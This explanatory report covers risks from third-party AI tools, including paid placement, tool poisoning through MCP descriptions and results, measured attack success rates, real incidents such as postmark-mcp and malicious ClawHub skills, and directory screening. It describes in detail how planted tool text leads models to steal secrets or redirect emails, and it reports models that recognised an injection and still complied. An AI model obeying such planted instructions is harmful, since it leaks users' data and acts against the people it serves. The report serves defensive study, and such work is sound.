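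**Paid placement.** Wang knew of no tool registry that auctioned positions, as search engines do. OpenAI has tested advertisements in ChatGPT, and its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that they do not influence answers and appear separately with a "sponsored" label. That statement covers advertisements beside an answer, not how the model chooses a plugin. If a platform did sell positions in the list of tools, Wang's results suggest that telling the model which positions were paid for would reduce the advantage the developer had bought.

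OpenAI competes with some of the developers whose plugins it lists. As of 2025, it told developers that the model would use ChatGPT's built-in capabilities if no connected tool was an obvious match. Its current rules also say that plugins should offer something those capabilities do not. Users may benefit, since a built-in function does not send their data to another company. But a third-party weather tool would have to be clearly more suitable than ChatGPT's own web search for the model to call it, and OpenAI decides how the two are compared.

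Developers discuss how to word their listings so that they are found. In the forum thread *ChatGPT apps metadata for discoverability*, one poster says that nearly all the early apps had very long descriptions, despite advice to write one or two sentences. Another says that extra length helped only when it added useful context, and that using the words people type mattered most. Such advice resembles ordinary search-engine optimisation and does not show that anyone is deceiving the model. A tool in a live catalogue could win a large share of calls because of its wording, its position or its quality. To separate these causes, researchers would need the platform's records of which tools the model had to choose from, in what order and with what text.

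## How can a tool description turn an assistant against its user?

An attacker can write a tool description that makes the model do something the user didn't ask for, such as read a private file or send a message to a different address. This is called tool poisoning, and it works because the model cannot reliably tell planted instructions from the user's. It differs from wording a description so that models choose the tool more often, because a developer who does that still wants to do the job the user asked for. In a large test in July 2026, published attacks almost never succeeded against some models but succeeded about half the time against others. Some of the more resistant models did much worse in other tests, where attackers could revise their text after each failure.

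### How an unused tool can change another tool's call

Suppose a user has connected an honest server that sends email and a malicious one that reports the weather.

1. The assistant asks both servers for their tools and puts all the definitions into the model's context.
2. The weather tool's description includes a passage, written for the model, about how to use the email tool.
3. The user asks the assistant to email a colleague.
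4. The model takes the passage as a rule for the job and changes the recipient.
5. The email server receives a valid call and sends the message to the attacker.

The weather tool never runs, so a log of calls shows only the trusted email tool. Neither server should be able to see into the other, but the model has access to both and can follow one server's instructions using the other's tools. An approval prompt helps only if it shows the full arguments and the user notices the wrong address. Tool search should reduce the exposure, because the weather definition would enter the context only when a search returned it.

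Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, distinguish three places where an attacker can plant text.

| Place | When it affects the model | Must a tool run first? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | While it plans which tools to call | No |
| Note on an input field | While it fills in the arguments | No |
| Tool result | While it decides what to do next | Yes |

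A tool's developer can also steal data through an input field. Attacks through a tool's results can come from other people, because a legitimate tool may fetch a web page or email in which someone else has planted malicious text.

An attack that works in a tool result may fail in a tool description. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. The paper suggests that a bare command stands out in a result because it is the newest text in the context, whereas a description is one of many, so text planted there also has to specify when to act and give a plausible reason. A model's record against planted text in web pages is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a poisoned tool description.

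### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP

The problem is older than MCP. When Iqbal and colleagues examined OpenAI's plugin store in June 2023, they classified the ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another by the attacker's goal. They looked for plugins with the features each attack would need. Six could take over a ChatGPT session, 12 could capture requests meant for another plugin, and 14 could capture all requests on a topic. These counts show what the plugins were able to do, and the researchers stress that bugs or careless design may explain them.

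The researchers' clearest example was AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product listings for Amazon. Its description contained an instruction, probably innocent, to reply only in English. Even when AMZPRO was enabled but not in use, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English and continued in English for the rest of the session. OpenAI told the researchers that the issues they had reported posed no security risk to the platform.

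Another early demonstration, in the blog post *ChatGPT Plugins*, used a tool's results. A plugin fetched a web page containing planted text, which led ChatGPT to call a second plugin, Expedia's, to search for flights. Planted text could also make ChatGPT write part of the conversation into the web address of an image. When ChatGPT loaded the image, the attacker's server received that part of the conversation. The post's author reported the image problem to OpenAI in April 2023, but OpenAI considered it a feature and planned no change.

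The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025). The security company built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. The tool's poisoned description led the assistant to read a settings file and a private login key, then pass both to the tool in an extra text field. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its prompt did not show the key. In a second experiment, a similar tool redirected email sent through another server's trusted tool, even though the user had named a recipient. The assistant did not mention the change in its reply.

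Three weeks later, in *Jumping the line*, the security firm Trail of Bits called the same weakness "line jumping", because the description takes effect before the model has called any tool. The description in its example included the false claim that the user's computer needed a special prefix on every command. The prefix opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. The assistants the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, added it to their commands. The firm doubted that human approval would catch this, because many coding assistants let users switch approval off and people often ask for help with commands they don't understand well enough to check.

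MCPTox measured how often these attacks worked. Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 test cases around 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers and tried them on 20 model settings. Each test added one poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones, and an attack succeeded only if the model called a legitimate tool to do the harm. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused outright. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in fewer than 3% of cases.

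Attacks that altered one argument of a tool call the user wanted succeeded 46.7% of the time, more often than attacks that triggered a different call. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B from 23.7% to 58.5%. MCPTox concludes that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better, but its evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. With reasoning on, attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time against Qwen3-14B and 41.8% against the smaller Qwen3-8B.

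### Attempted and completed leaks

MCPTox recorded which tool calls a model requested, but not whether any data left the machine. Shaikh and Montaruli actually ran the tools. They also compared frameworks, the software libraries developers use to connect models to tools, to see whether the frameworks offer any protection.

Each run had an honest server, with tools for reading files and sending web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned tool definitions or results. A shared folder held a file with a secret marker. The user's request was harmless, but the planted text was meant to make the model send the secret to a test server standing in for the attacker's. The researchers tested every combination of 12 setups (11 frameworks and OpenAI's API used directly), 18 models and 45 scenarios, for a total of 9,720 runs. They excluded 505 runs that failed or that a framework could not support.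 Of the remaining 9,215 runs, 2,113 (22.9%) counted as successful attacks.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The test server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% |
| The test server received a request, but not the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The model made a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the test server | 1,371 | 64.9% |

Confirmed theft therefore occurred in 2.8% of the 9,215 runs. The model took at least one step for the attacker in 22.9% of runs.

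The rate of theft in a real attack would probably lie between the two. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the model put the test server's address in a call to one of the malicious server's own tools, which returned a dummy reply and forwarded nothing. A real attacker would have received the arguments in those calls, but the study does not report how many contained the secret. In another 290 runs, the model read the secret file without sending it anywhere.

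The measurements seem reliable. The researchers checked 1,259 transcripts by hand, and when they repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

### Which models resisted

The choice of model made far more difference than the choice of framework.

| Developer | Success rate of attacks on each model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 0.4%; Opus 4.8, 1.5%; Sonnet 5, 1.9%; Haiku 4.5, 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5, 14.5% |
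| DeepSeek | R1, 3.6%; V3.2, 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B, 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, 12.4%; GPT-OSS-120B, 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2, 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B, 34.3%; Large 3, 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout, 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick, 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B, 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro, 49.7% |

The attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5 in two of 465 runs. The study left out most of the model's other runs because a content filter at its provider had stopped them before the model produced anything. Counting those as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but an attacker gains nothing from a blocked request. Claude Opus 4.8's results are better evidence that a model can recognise the attack, since it refused 223 times and cited the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5, however, identified the text as a prompt injection in four of its ten failures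 and still made the call.

A model can also have a low rate because it is bad at using tools. Shaikh and Montaruli did not rule this out by testing whether the models could finish the same tasks without a poisoned tool. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6% in their test but 70.9% in MCPTox.

Newer models were not always more resistant. Anthropic's newest three did far better than its older two, but Mistral Large 3 had twice the rate of Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in training its models to behave safely, though they did not measure that investment.

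Plainly worded instructions in tool descriptions worked better than disguised ones. They accounted for 1,460 of the 2,113 successes, while text hidden in invisible characters failed in all 209 runs. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the leak as a compliance requirement succeeded 66% of the time.

Some tests of MCP security give much higher rates because they cover other attacks as well. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 64.4% across nine models and 25 types of attack. The type that redirects the network connection, which is not visible to the model, succeeded every time. For tool poisoning alone, the rates ranged from zero for GPT-5.5 to 67% for a small Llama 3.2 model, with 15 trials each.

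### What the frameworks contributed

None of the frameworks had a defence designed to stop tool poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli traced each framework's code and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model without checking for instructions, web addresses, encoded text or unusual length. Three frameworks had unusual results for reasons other than a deliberate defence.

| Setup | Success rate | Likely reason |
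|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 4.6% | Rarely completes the outgoing call the model requests |
| Pydantic AI | 16.6% | Rejects a tool whose name is already in use |
| Eight other frameworks and the plain OpenAI interface | 23.4–26.1% | No defence |
| smolagents | 34.4% | Presents tools to the model as code |

The middle group has nine members because the researchers count the plain interface as a framework. Its rate of 25.3% was close to those of the eight real frameworks. AG2's low rate does not show that its design is safer, because the model still produced the harmful calls, and they would go through if they were run in a different way.

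The test's design may partly explain why the middle group's results were similar. In 14 scenarios, the malicious server reused the name of a legitimate tool, which is why Pydantic AI blocked them. Five other frameworks would have failed or dropped one of the two definitions, so the researchers merged the lists themselves and kept the malicious version. In ordinary use, some of these frameworks might also have stopped a few attacks by accident.

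Results for individual models can also vary more than the averages show. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine setups in the middle group, so a developer using that model should test the exact combination they plan to use.

### Why the vendors rejected the reports

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organisations before publishing, and all five were rejected. Only the report on Haystack was classed as tool poisoning. The others concerned related weaknesses, such as changes to a definition after approval. The replies gave different reasons:

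- The maintainers of MCP's software development kit said that protection should come from "host-side review of tool calls", which means the assistant has to provide it.
- LangChain said its library should pass on exactly what the server supplies and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". It answered a second report, about unchecked inputs, by saying that the software worked as intended.
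- Microsoft said that an attacker would already need to control the server, and that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.
- deepset, which makes Haystack, said users should vet a server as they would any other outside service. It agreed to make this clearer in its documentation.

The vendors have a reasonable case when a server runs on the user's own computer. The server can often read the user's files directly, so a poisoned description adds less to what its developer could already do. It would also be hard for a framework to separate malicious instructions from legitimate ones. Legitimate descriptions often include instructions on when to use another tool, as Tiwari's repaired example did, and the researchers' simple scanner missed more than half of the attack scenarios.

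The argument is weaker for remote servers. A remote server cannot open files on the user's computer, but its description may lead the model to fetch them with another tool. Telling users to vet servers also assumes that they can see the descriptions, which many assistants hide, and that the descriptions won't change.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that no layer accepts responsibility for the problem, which is slightly overstated because the replies assign responsibility to assistants' makers and to users. But in their tests, nearly all the protection came from the models, and they note that no model provider guarantees resistance to injection. The MCP revision released four days after their test run does not appear to solve this. Kale argues that it shifts security enforcement from the protocol to developers and the machines at each end of a connection.

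### Attackers who adapt

Every model faced the same 45 scenarios, which came from published techniques. The researchers acknowledge that a model may have resisted the attacks partly because it had seen similar ones in training. A real attacker could test a description privately on the target model, revise it until it worked, and only then publish the tool. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a study of twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Once the attackers adapted, they beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

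*BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the effect on 1,024 web-browsing tasks. The attacker began with a fixed piece of planted text and could revise it, with up to 64 attempts per task. The last two columns divide the adapted attacks into those meant to change the assistant's answer and those meant to make it change something in an application.

| Model | Original text | Adapted text | Adapted, to change an answer | Adapted, to change an application |
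|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |

These models look almost equally safe with the original text, but adapting it reveals large differences between them. Claude Sonnet 5 was much better at resisting attempts to change an application, which are closer to what an attacker would usually use a poisoned tool to do.

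In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts. Each attempt used text planted in a tool result to try to get a model to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attempt in 66 of 100 scenarios. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did so in only one.

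Attacks also succeeded more often when the attacking agents ran on a stronger model. Gemini 4 Argon resisted all of the first 150 attempts in every scenario when the attackers ran on weaker Gemini models, but in 87% of scenarios when they ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself. Better models may therefore improve attacks as well as defences.

These figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user. The attacks had harmless goals, which made them harder for the models to detect, and the researchers had switched off Google's defences outside the model. Kurakin and colleagues ran a separate test with those defences on, using scenarios with malicious goals from an established benchmark. They succeeded in 6 of 80 cases against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash, though this test used a different attacking model and allowed only 25 attempts per case.

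An attacker can also make success more likely by choosing a goal close to the user's request. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared such goals with fixed, unrelated ones, allowing three attempts at each.

| Model | Fixed goal | Nearby goal, wrong result | Nearby goal, harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

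*ConArtist* (2026) tested assistants that operate a computer. An adaptive attacker with three attempts succeeded 17.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 21.4% against GPT-5.4. The models were better at avoiding clearly harmful results than wrong ones, which is relevant to tool poisoning because a changed recipient or account number can look like a normal part of the job.

All four tests planted text in content the assistant encountered while working, not in tool definitions, so their rates cannot simply replace the 0.4% for Claude Fable 5, especially since MCPTox found that attacks do not transfer well from results to descriptions. But the tests show that a low rate against fixed text is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve. A tool's developer is well placed to adapt the text, because the assistant loads the definition again in new conversations and the developer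 needs only one version that works.

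## What harm have third-party tools done in practice?

Most of the documented harm from third-party tools has come from malicious software that people installed or from flaws in legitimate servers. None of the best-documented incidents began with a model choosing a bad tool because of its description. Some malicious skills gave models harmful instructions, but only after people had installed them.

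The incidents fall into four types:

- Impersonation: an attacker publishes a tool under a trusted name, or claims a purpose the tool does not serve.
- Redefinition after approval: a tool that people already use changes its definition or behaviour.
- Flaw in an honest server: an outsider breaks in through a tool whose developer meant no harm.
- Manipulation through descriptions: text written for the model causes the harm.

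| Case | Type | Active | Known damage | Role of the model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | Impersonation, then redefinition | September 2025 | Copied users' email to an outsider; number of messages unknown | None known |
| ClawHub skills | Impersonation, with some manipulation | From January 2026 | Hundreds of malicious skills; number of victims unknown | None known, though some skills instructed the model once installed |
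| Fake crypto-exchange servers | Impersonation | Wider operation since at least April 2026 | About $49,900 paid to the operation's addresses | None |
| Mittwald | Flaw in an honest server | 27 October to 4 November 2026 | 56 customer projects compromised | None |

### An email tool that began copying messages

In September 2025 a developer using the name "phanpak" published `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The package let an assistant send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. The developer had copied the code from Postmark's genuine MCP server of the same name on GitHub. Postmark says it never published its server on npm.

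The security company Koi, which discovered the theft, reports that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's address. Nothing else changed, so the tool gave the model the same description as before and the usual report that the email had been sent. The model's choice of tool made no difference, because users had already installed the package and the assistant was using its email tool.

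Koi says users trusted the package because the developer had a real name, a history of legitimate projects and a tool that had worked for months. The last point is doubtful, because ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which leaves two days for all 15 clean versions. Postmark's name was probably a bigger reason for users' trust than the package's record.

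Koi established what the code did, but the scale of the theft is also uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that a fifth were in use, at about 300 organisations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 copied emails a day. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared. Some of those downloads were probably of clean versions, and automated systems also download packages.

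OSV, a public database of software flaws, listed the package as malicious on 26 September, nine days after the bad version appeared (*MAL-2025-47604*, 2025). The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch. This did not remove it from users' machines, so the copying could continue until each user uninstalled it.

### Skills with a false prerequisite

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is an open marketplace of skills for it. In early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc.

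A typical skill offered something useful, such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet or summarising videos, but its documentation told the user to install another program first. *ASTELD* (2026) describes how attackers used fake error messages to persuade people to paste in commands that installed Atomic Stealer, which takes browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Apple computers. In these cases the attackers deceived the person rather than the model.

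*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that the attackers used names close to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, which put the malicious skills above legitimate ones. It also reports that installed skills contained text telling assistants to find login details on the user's computer and send them out. This text manipulated the assistants after installation and did not affect which skill anyone chose.

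Later researchers found more malicious skills, but these made up a much smaller share of a growing marketplace. By 5 February, analysts had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a ClawHub snapshot from 20 April and confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157, or just under 1%, compared with 12% in Koi's audit. Two publishers were responsible for 88% of the malicious skills. An earlier study of several public registries, cited in *SKILLLITE* (2026), confirmed only 157 malicious skills among 98,380.

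These totals depend on how the researchers counted. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand, but it counted a skill again if it reappeared under a new name or author. A large total may reflect one persistent attacker uploading many copies. The researchers also did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged.

The campaign was busiest in its first weeks. Secure Blink dates a large wave of uploads to between 27 January and 1 February, the day Koi disclosed the campaign, but malicious skills stayed available for much longer. Trend Micro found a related set on other skill sites after ClawHub had removed its copies. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 skills in the April snapshot were still identifiable in ClawHub's public records, and none of those came from the two main publishers.

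No one knows how many people these skills harmed, and download counts are not a reliable guide because the attackers inflated them. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 malicious skills across seven registries and found that 89.8% were built to steal data.

### Servers that attacked before any tool call

In November 2026 the security firm Apiiro reported two malicious MCP servers on GitHub. They were disguised as tools for checking a wallet's points and trading volume on Lighter and Aster, two cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards token giveaways. Users had to copy a server from GitHub and connect it to a coding assistant such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

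The attack began as soon as the assistant started the server. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes Apiiro's test on a Windows computer, in which the server fetched its malware after about 18 seconds. One program stole data, and another replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with one of 23 built-in addresses, so a user who pasted an address could pay the attackers by mistake.

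None of this required the model to call a tool, so an approval prompt for a tool call would have come too late. The wording of the tool descriptions made no difference either, because the malware ran regardless of what the model read.

The attackers had put their effort into making their projects look popular on GitHub. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to come from a batch of fake accounts. A bot had made nearly all of the 26,511 recorded code changes, which made the projects look active. One of the attackers' projects came first in 18 of the 54 searches Apiiro tried.

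The 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, valued at mid-November prices. This is the clearest sum of money in any of these cases, but it is a poor measure of what users of the two servers lost, because it counts payments received rather than victims' losses. Some of the money may also have come through other projects. Only two of the wider operation's 36 live GitHub projects were MCP servers, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), and the rest included trading bots and wallet tools. The figure also leaves out whatever the attackers gained from stolen passwords. Apiiro found three other wallets that someone had emptied within minutes of adding just enough to cover the fees, which suggests that the attackers held the keys.

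The operation had been running since at least April. GitHub had removed 17 of its projects by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

Other attackers have imitated particular MCP servers. The security company Straiker found a malicious copy of a server for the Oura health tracker, promoted by a network of fake accounts and listed on the registry MCP Market. In June 2026, OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) recorded an npm package, `mcp-server-github`, whose name resembles that of the official GitHub server. Installing it sent the computer's name and the current folder's location to an outsider, even if no assistant started the server.

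### A flaw in a genuine company's server

Mittwald is a German company that hosts websites, mainly for web agencies. Its MCP server let customers manage their websites through an AI assistant. Customers had good reason to trust the server, since Mittwald already held their data.

KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) gives the company's account of the breach. An attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October, then behaved like an ordinary customer for several days. On 27 October the attacker opened a new account and exploited the flaw within minutes. Mittwald noticed unusual activity on 4 November and switched the server off.

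The attacker stole session tokens, the codes a service issues after login to keep the user logged in. Each token gave access to every project its owner could reach. David (2026) points out in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* that a stolen token also bypasses two-factor authentication, because the user has already passed that check.

Mittwald confirmed that the attacker had compromised 56 customer projects. It found no sign that anyone had published customer data, and it told affected customers privately whether the attacker had retrieved their files, databases or mailboxes. The company cancelled all the tokens. A second attack on 12 November came through a flaw in Mittwald's website, not the MCP server, and the company found no evidence of access to its internal systems.

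The attacker exploited the server directly, so the model's choice played no part and an accurate tool description would not have helped. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software it used. Mittwald believes the attacker used AI, but its only evidence is the speed of the steps in its logs, and an ordinary script could also work that fast.

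Chainstack, a blockchain services company, reported a similar breach in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026), an attacker got in through a test environment, where an MCP server that required no login had full administrator rights. The attacker later reached a live database containing customers' names and email addresses.

### How many servers are open to attack

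Breaches like these show that a flawed server can cause harm. The number of flawed servers does not measure how much harm has occurred, because many may never be attacked or hold anything worth stealing.

In July 2026, Padilla searched eleven public sources for MCP servers on the internet, confirmed 640 and ran security tests on 414 (*Exposed by Design*, 2026). The tests found 68 vulnerabilities that warranted a report to the developers. Some allowed database commands that should have been blocked, and others made a server send requests to private addresses inside its own network. If each vulnerability was on a different server, they affected about 16% of the servers tested.

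Some of these findings rest on indirect evidence. In one case, the evidence that a server had contacted a private address was its response time of 11.9 seconds, instead of the usual 0.3. Measuring response time is a reasonable way to test a live system without taking data, but it is weaker proof than a completed break-in.

Padilla also found that 91.8% of the tested servers did not use OAuth, the login standard that MCP supports. Across the 640 confirmed servers, 687 tools could run commands on the server's machine without access controls. The second figure is more worrying because a public weather server may not need a login, but very few services have a good reason to let strangers run commands.

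Many of these servers were also short-lived. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in the third round of measurements, 41.6% were gone three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers release servers without a security review. But some may have been brief experiments with no users, so their flaws would have harmed nobody.

These figures measure exposure rather than harm, and a server that scores well on them can still be dangerous. Mittwald's server, for example, required customers to log in, so a count of servers without logins would not have included it.

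Attackers look for exposed servers. The security firm Wiz set up decoys that imitated MCP servers and LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to AI models. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that attackers tried to steal login details from the decoys, run commands on them and plant instructions for a model. The decoys had no customers, so the attacks show intent but aren't evidence of actual harm.

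### Has a description ever lured a model?

Most known harm appears to have come from bad software. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub and found that most were ordinary supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides harmful code in something other people install. A few large campaigns accounted for most of the collection.

Some skills did work by steering the model. The paper describes two, `moltbookagent` and `publish-dist`, that were written to give the assistant a new identity and replace its standing instructions. Another, `project-init`, made the assistant fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. In *MalSkills*, deceiving the model or overriding its instructions was the second most common behaviour after data theft. Manipulation through text is therefore no longer confined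 to the laboratory, although these studies confirmed only what the skills could do, not that they had harmed anyone.

The closest evidence that a model's own choice can lead to harm involves software it recommends, not a tool it calls. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) found about 7,600 malicious GitHub projects, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. They had more than 600 listings in public registries. Island, which sells a secure web browser to businesses, then asked three assistants to find free tools, without showing them any of the malicious projects.

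| Assistant | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | A free Walmart MCP server | Recommended a malicious project first |
| ChatGPT | The same | Listed three options and called the malicious one the best place to start |
| Claude Code | A free skill for writing film-style prompts | Recommended a safe project, but also gave the malicious one's installation steps |

One of the steps Claude Code repeated was to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs it noticed the suspicious files and refused to recommend the project. Island does not say how many runs it made, so these examples show that the failure is possible but not how often it happens. Asking for something free may have led the assistants towards obscure projects. In each case a person would still have had to install the software, and Island does not identify anyone who did so on an assistant's advice.

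Island also counted more than 14 million downloads across about 200 projects in the wider operation. Many of those projects had nothing to do with AI tools, and a download does not prove that anyone ran the malware.

A model can also put a user at risk without an attacker. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding assistants install abandoned servers that appeared in their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody will fix. This fits the finding by Blankenstein and colleagues that repeated mentions of a service in training text made a model choose it more often. A once-popular server may therefore keep attracting new users long after its developer has stopped maintaining it.

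### Why such cases might go unnoticed

The lack of confirmed cases does not show that models are rarely lured by tool descriptions, because such a case might not leave the kinds of evidence that exposed the known incidents. Koi found a suspicious line in a public package, Apiiro found malware and the addresses that received the money, and Mittwald saw unusual activity in its own systems. A model that follows a poisoned description makes a valid call to a tool the user has connected, and malicious code need not run on the user's computer.

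Victims may also blame the model for harm that a tool caused. If an assistant sends an email to the wrong address, most people would assume the model made a mistake. To find the real cause, someone would have to recover the tool descriptions that were in the context at the time. Koi found the line added to `postmark-mcp` by inspecting the package, which would not have been possible if the developer had run it as a remote service.

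Harm from a biased choice of tool is even harder to detect. If an assistant picks a slower or less accurate weather service because its developer made bigger claims in the listing, the user will probably never know that a better one was available.

Which attacks are found also depends on who is looking. Many of these reports come from security companies whose products check software packages or downloads, so they are more likely to find malicious packages than misleading sentences. The skill studies are a partial exception, because several examined written instructions as well as code. They found text aimed at models, but data theft was still far more common.

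Another, simpler explanation for the lack of cases is that an attacker whose program already runs on the user's computer gains little by also poisoning a tool's description. If more people move to assistants that connect only to remote servers, attackers will have more reason to target the model, and past incidents, which mostly involved installed software, will become a weaker guide to the risk.

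## What do directories check, and what do they miss?

OpenAI and Anthropic screen third-party tools before listing them. They check the text of a tool's definition and, in some cases, its responses to test requests, but neither company asks for a remote server's code at submission. A developer can therefore pass the screening and still keep or sell the data that users send. The official MCP Registry checks little beyond whether a publisher controls the name it registers under. Any approval can also go out of date, because a developer can change a live tool the next day.

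### Who the developer is and what the tool does

The table compares the admission procedures on the four things a user takes on trust.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic, "Community" label | Anthropic, "Verified" label | MCP Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the developer is | Verified person or business, with proof of control over the server's domain | Paid Claude account, with no proof of domain ownership | As for Community | Proof of control over the first part of the server's name |
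| What the tool does | Automated or manual review, using the developer's test cases | Developer confirms having run every tool | A reviewer also tests every tool | No test |
| What else it does | Three required annotations and a ban on hidden effects | Required annotations and a ban on unexpected functions | As for Community | No check |
| Whether its text steers the model | Banned, with automated checks | Banned, with an automated scan | As for Community | No specific rule |

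OpenAI checks identity most closely. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires developers to verify the personal or business name that the directory will display. They must then prove that they control the server's domain by publishing a code from OpenAI at a set address on that domain. OpenAI also refuses plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service. That rule would cover a copy like `postmark-mcp`, whose developer had no connection with Postmark.

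Anthropic relies more on what developers declare. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a server, although in an organisation's account only an owner can. Anthropic asks developers whether the service behind the server is their own, a partner's that they have permission to use, or one they don't control. Its policy requires them to verify that they own or control the addresses their software connects to, but Anthropic doesn't ask for technical proof.

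According to its documentation, the MCP Registry requires publishers to show that they control the namespace, the first part of a server's name, through GitHub, a domain record or a file on their website. For Docker images, a type of software package, it also requires a label inside the image that matches the server's name. These checks stop a stranger from publishing under another developer's namespace, but they do not establish who the developer is, since an anonymous person with a GitHub account can pass. They also do not stop someone from publishing under a similar name.

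To test what a tool does, OpenAI asks for five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not, each with the expected behaviour, plus a video demonstration. If the service needs a login, the developer also supplies a test account. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists common reasons for rejection:

- OpenAI cannot connect to the server or log in.
- A test case gives the wrong result.
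- The tool returns personal data that the privacy policy does not mention.
- An annotation does not fit what the tool does.

These tests can show that a plugin works, but only in the cases the developer chose. A weather tool might pass in five cities and be wrong in a sixth. OpenAI says only that it "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a listing does not prove that a person has tried the plugin.

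A developer whose plugin fails receives the reasons by email and can appeal by replying. Appeals against automated findings about a tool are separate and go to OpenAI's review team. Developers must fix setup and validation errors before they submit, but they can leave other automated findings for the team to consider.

### Side effects

Both companies use annotations to disclose side effects. OpenAI requires an explicit true or false for the read-only, destructive and open-world labels. Its definition of "destructive" includes irreversible messages and transactions, so a tool that sends email needs that label. Yao and colleagues used the same cautious reading, while MCP's maintainers left the question open.

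Both companies also restrict tools that are too general to label, because an entry that looks harmless could otherwise include a delete command. Anthropic rejects a tool that can both read and change data, even if its description explains which operations are safe. The developer must put reading and changing data in separate tools. OpenAI does not allow a general-purpose tool to run operations that the developer has not listed separately for review.

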